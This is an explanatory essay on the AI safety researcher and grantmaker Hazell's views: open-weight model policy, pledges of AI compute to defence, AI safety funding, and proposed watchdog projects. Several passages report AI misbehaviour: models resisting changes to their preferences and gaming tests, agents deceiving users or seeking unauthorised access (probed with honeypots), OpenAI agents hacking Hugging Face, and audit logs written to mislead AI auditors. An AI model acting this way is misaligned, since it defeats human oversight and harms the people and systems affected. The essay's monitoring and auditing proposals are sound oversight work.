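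The signatories have a good case. With an open-weight model, a hospital or small company can keep its data on its own computers, adapt the model to its work, and avoid depending on one supplier's prices. Outside researchers can examine the model for flaws. Closed models can also fail or be hacked, and if everybody relies on a few of them, one failure affects everybody. The signatories concede that developers lose control of open weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. A breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gives this argument some practical support. The company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

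Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he doubts that openness favours defenders. He fears that someone might use a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on the output of another). Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, objects that Anthropic would instead ban everything that makes such models good. Both sides have commercial interests, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and several signatories sell the chips and computing services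 that open ones run on.

The US government debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). Most of the later American proposals concern where a model comes from. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build American open-weight alternatives. Their worries include dependence on China and hidden flaws, which Anderljung and Hazell's framework doesn't cover. As a measure against misuse, though, the bar would do badly on Anderljung and Hazell's formula. It would block honest use but almost no crime, because a fraudster could still download the model.

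Testing models before release fits the framework much better. It would leave most models unrestricted and produce the evidence that Hazell thought policymakers lacked. Developers of open models can delay a release to allow for this kind of work. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But mandatory tests would work only if China took part. Webster finds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. In the United States, the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly left out open models as of August 2026. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 but finished on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai released the model publicly.

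## What does Hazell want AI governance funders to pay for, and why?

Phishing is a small part of what worries Hazell about AI. In April 2024 he wrote that AI progress at its default pace over the next decade or two would bring an unacceptable risk of existential catastrophe without a serious effort to govern AI and align it (make it do what people intend). He estimated the risk as "at least high single digits" per cent, and feared that humanity could be permanently disempowered. In July 2025 he thought there was a real chance that within ten years somebody would build AI capable of causing a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.

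The earlier statement is about whether such systems will do the damage and the later one is about whether they will exist, so they don't show that Hazell had become more worried. He doesn't derive his percentage from anything, so it is an informed opinion rather than an estimate. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance team Hazell worked on, sounds gloomier. Based on his own reasoning alone, he thinks everyone will probably die or be severely disempowered if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions. He is more agnostic once he takes other people's views into account. Unlike Hazell's figure, his judgement assumes that somebody builds it.

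### Spending AI on defence

Hazell's proposal for developers starts from what he calls cognitive assets, the quantity and quality of AI thinking that a developer can use over a given period. For a company with LLMs, the quantity is the number of tokens it can generate, which depends mostly on its computing power. The quality is how useful those tokens are, which depends on its models' capability.

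A developer can sell its cognitive assets, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they charge by the token, and Hazell thinks most of those sales benefit society. But it can also use them to design better training algorithms, run experiments or make more chips, which gives it more cognitive assets to use in the same way. Hazell fears this loop could produce systems that vastly outperform people at almost all mental work, perhaps within months. He also fears that competition, money and prestige will push developers to start it before anyone is ready.

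He therefore wants developers to pledge a share of their cognitive assets to defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies and institutions that protect against catastrophe. The developers' AI systems would work on aligning and controlling other AI systems, on policy, and on defences against hacking and disease. A developer could write the pledge into its charter or put a safety-focused body in charge of the pledged share.

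Hazell acknowledges that a developer that gives up part of its research capacity may fall behind one that doesn't, so developers might be willing to sign a joint pledge but not to go first. He replies that they could agree on shared principles through a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that some had already made commitments alone. His example was OpenAI, which promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI.

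OpenAI's promise turned out to be a bad example. In May 2024, about six weeks after Hazell's post, OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the computing power, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had never delivered it. The promise was also weaker than the one Hazell wanted, because it covered a fixed amount. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of what it has today is 2.5% of what it will have in three years.

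So the objection has held up better than the reply. A joint pledge might still work, but only if outsiders could check it and someone defined what counts as defence, which Hazell admits is hard in advance. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a developer could meet its pledge with work it would have done anyway.

People outside the big developers can also build defences. Reletter's index of Hazell's newsletter, *Secret Third Thing*, lists a later post called *You actually can just go build defensive tech*. The post opens by observing that the mood in AI policy had changed since 2023, when it was possible to hold an "AI safety summit" and get important people to sign statements about future AI. Outside projects need funding, and Hazell's job was to help decide which ones got it.

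### What a grantmaker does

In what Hazell calls passive grantmaking, an applicant sends a proposal, and the grantmaker investigates it and, if it looks good, recommends it to senior colleagues. He could also ask for a bigger budget for one part of a project, suggest a new hire, or make the second half of the money depend on the first half's results. In active grantmaking, the funder decides that an organisation ought to exist and looks for someone to found it. Hazell guesses that he spent another third of his time on work not directly about grants, such as advising organisations, writing strategy memos, hiring and introducing people to each other.

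Hazell thinks far too few people investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work and that they would direct more than $1 billion in 2026, though he says the estimate took him 20 minutes and deserves little confidence. That works out at roughly $17 million to $33 million each. He regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them.

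The money has grown as he expected. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Staff numbers have grown more slowly. Hazell roughly estimates from old staff lists that the number of programme staff rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 in the three years to the end of 2025. He blames the slower growth on a shortage of experienced people who can manage others, understandable caution about giving new staff power over large sums, and probably mistakes in hiring too slowly.

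It is less certain that more grantmakers would find more good grants. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at the same organisation, agreed that a lack of staff had held his team back. But he said that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an announcement by another funder, also identifies organisations, rather than money, as the scarce resource. Hazell argues that grantmakers can create the missing proposals by recruiting founders and pitching ideas to them.

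His main example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which he takes from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS. The programme has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to around 100 at a time, and it reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is impressive, but the funder picked the example, and it doesn't show how many similar grants failed. Hazell says many of the best successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders can't check most of the track record.

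### People first, then projects

Early on, Hazell focused on funding people's careers. *AI Governance Talent Profiles We’d Like to See* (2023) describes twelve kinds of people he hoped would apply for career grants, based partly on conversations with experts in the field. Most already had a profession. They included chip engineers who could design hardware measures to help countries or companies coordinate, security specialists who had protected a big technology company, lawyers who knew antitrust or liability, economists who studied growth, and Washington policy professionals, preferably ones who had worked with both parties. The grants could pay for a degree, an unpaid internship or a few months of exploring a career change.

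In July 2024 he announced a call for proposals for his employer. Anyone could send a short expression of interest in one of six areas: technical AI governance (technical work that makes AI rules workable), policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Money for strong applications might come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, or from more than 20 other donors. By March 2026 Coefficient Giving had paused the call, partly to free staff for active grantmaking.

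A year after the call, Hazell published a list of ten projects he wanted people to start. He stressed that he was speaking for himself, not Open Philanthropy, that many of the ideas came from other people, and that applying to work on one wouldn't guarantee a grant. He has no spreadsheet estimating how much each project would reduce the risk, and says he wouldn't trust one if he had it.

Four of the projects would help people understand what is going on:

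- a communications firm for AI safety organisations, whose researchers often don't know how to pitch an article to a newspaper;
- regularly updated reviews of the evidence on questions such as whether AI systems scheme against their users;
- AI fact-checking tools with open code and published tests for bias;
- a research group that measures how AI affects jobs, hiring and productivity.

One reader doubted there would be enough demand for the communications firm, since many technical safety groups write mainly for other researchers. The economic research is easier to justify. Governments need to know how much AI has changed a law firm's work, and a high score on a law exam doesn't show much about that.

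Hazell wants funders to pay for a part-time course, perhaps six weeks long, to teach experienced security engineers how to protect AI models from theft. A stolen model is as hard to control as an open-weight one. He also wants a research organisation for technical AI governance. It might work out how to enforce a rule about computing power, or how an auditor could examine a model without making the model easier to steal.

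The last of these three is a detailed plan for spending $10 billion on AI safety research and on making society more resilient. Hazell reasons that a government or group of donors might suddenly want to spend that much after a frightening incident, and nobody would know how. That scenario looks less far-fetched now than in 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Only part of that would go to AI safety.

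### Watching AI systems and their makers

The other three projects would provide the outside checks that a voluntary pledge lacks.

**Misbehaving agents.** An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running programs or using websites. Hazell wants an organisation that looks for signs that agents in real use are deceiving people, manipulating them or pursuing goals nobody gave them. It could study anonymised records with the help of AI companies, interview businesses that use agents heavily, and publish case studies. It could also set up honeypots, decoy systems that test whether an agent will try to gain access it shouldn't have.

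For years, people worried about this mainly because of theoretical arguments and a few artificial experiments. By 2025, models had tried to stop developers from changing their preferences and had gamed their tests. Hazell wanted to know whether and how often such behavior was occurring outside the laboratory. Each of his methods has a limitation. A honeypot is more realistic than earlier tests, but it is still a test. Companies own the records and may not want to share embarrassing ones. Interviews and published cases can reveal that a problem exists but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many incidents go unnoticed.

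In late 2025, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruitment post by the head of his employer's AI governance team, still listed tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in real-world use and a stronger system for reporting incidents among the gaps that no significant project was filling. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face over several days. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that OpenAI brought in two main outside organisations afterwards. One was Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that Coefficient Giving funds, and its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation. This shows that outsiders can investigate a serious incident, but they came in after a conspicuous attack and at the company's request. The organisation Hazell proposes would look for problems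 routinely, including ones that nobody had reported.

Hazell wants funders to pay for **a monitor of AI companies**, which could be an organisation or one very good analyst. It would track how companies test their models, which safeguards they actually use, and whether they follow their responsible scaling policies, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Important changes to these policies can be subtle or buried in long technical documents, so the monitor would explain them to policymakers and company employees, and perhaps publish a quarterly scorecard.

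Several people were already doing parts of this when Hazell wrote his list. Zach Stein-Perlman ran both AI Lab Watch, which rated companies' safety procedures, and AI Safety Claims Analysis, which checked what companies said about their models. The Midas Project tracked whether companies had kept the promises they made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and SaferAI graded their risk management. Hazell knew that people were already working in some areas on his list and said he wanted more. Such monitors rely mainly on what companies publish or what employees tell them, so they can catch a company weakening a written policy much more easily than a company quietly ignoring one.

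**AI auditors.** Somebody has to look at a company's internal records to find out whether it follows its policy. Human auditors are slow and expensive, and companies worry that they will leak secrets. Hazell suggests building AI agents that read the documents and logs, check whether staff followed the safety procedures, and report the result. These audits could happen more often, and the company could wipe the agent's memory afterwards to protect its secrets.

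He concedes that this could make security much worse. An attacker who took control of the auditor could make it approve unsafe practices, or use its access to plant weaknesses in the company's systems. Hazell expects that some security staff would refuse to give an AI system that kind of access, and thinks that would be reasonable. Limiting the auditor to reading copies of records on an isolated machine would remove much of the danger to the company. But the auditor could still approve unsafe practices, because the company being audited supplies the logs, and they can contain text written to mislead the AI. People would therefore still need to check a sample of the results.

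GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* says its researchers developed frameworks for third-party compliance reviews. These provide the groundwork for human audits, and an AI auditor would also need a clear account of what to check. AI systems already test other AI systems. Anthropic released a tool for this, Petri, in October 2025, but it examines how a model behaves in conversation rather than how a company behaves, which Hazell's auditor would do.

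Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders, compares AI with aviation, which has incident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors. It says that AI had nothing similar until recently and that people are only now starting to build equivalents.

### The power of one funder

Hazell describes Coefficient Giving as the largest AI safety funder by a wide margin. If it decides against a kind of work, that work may not happen. Its recent efforts to speed up have also left decisions to fewer people, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

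In late 2024, a critic argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that Good Ventures was unwilling to fund several kinds of work, including right-of-centre policy work, and supplied at least 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures had said it was the wrong funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but that the limits were narrower than people believed and his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. He said that millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but that after years of searching his team still lacked enough promising proposals.

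The critic answered that Muehlhauser's team rarely met the people who could do this work, partly because of the funder's own earlier choices. This is a fair point. People seldom apply to a funder they expect to refuse them, so a shortage of proposals doesn't prove that the funder's preferences do no harm. Muehlhauser also denied the 95% figure, particularly for his own team. In 2025, donors other than Good Ventures gave over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed across all its causes, or about a fifth. The critic would count only the part that those donors wouldn't have given anyway.

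Another complaint is that AI safety funders spend too much on developing ideas and not enough on political work. One forum writer argues that researchers have already produced a dozen good policy ideas, but that there is nobody to turn them into draft laws or campaign for them. Hazell's list is open to this criticism, since none of the ten projects would lobby for legislation. Muehlhauser agrees that a lack of political will is the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, but thinks public argument can have only a limited effect while the evidence remains unclear. He credits most of the concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and companies' safety policies, to people who worked behind the scenes for years. In 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

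The funder has ties to AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky went on to work there. A commenter on Hazell's post about grantmaking blamed Anthropic shareholdings for the lack of money for campaigns to pause AI development. In the 2024 discussion, Muehlhauser posted a colleague's collection of public criticisms of leading AI companies by Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees. He had to correct it because two of the people listed worked for a publication the funder had never supported. The collection shows that people can take the funder's money and still criticise the companies, but not whether the funder turns down projects that would hurt the companies more, such as a campaign for a pause. A public list of rejected proposals, with reasons, would be better evidence of that.

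Stan adds a newer worry, that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. If much of the next wave of donations comes from people who own AI shares, a fall in share prices would shrink the budgets of the organisations that watch the companies. Those donors would also lose money if an investigation seriously damaged a company they part-owned. Redwood's work on the Hugging Face attack shows that a group with philanthropic funding can investigate OpenAI, and Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million over two years to expand Redwood. Public money, or donations from people with no stake in the industry, would make such groups less exposed to both problems.
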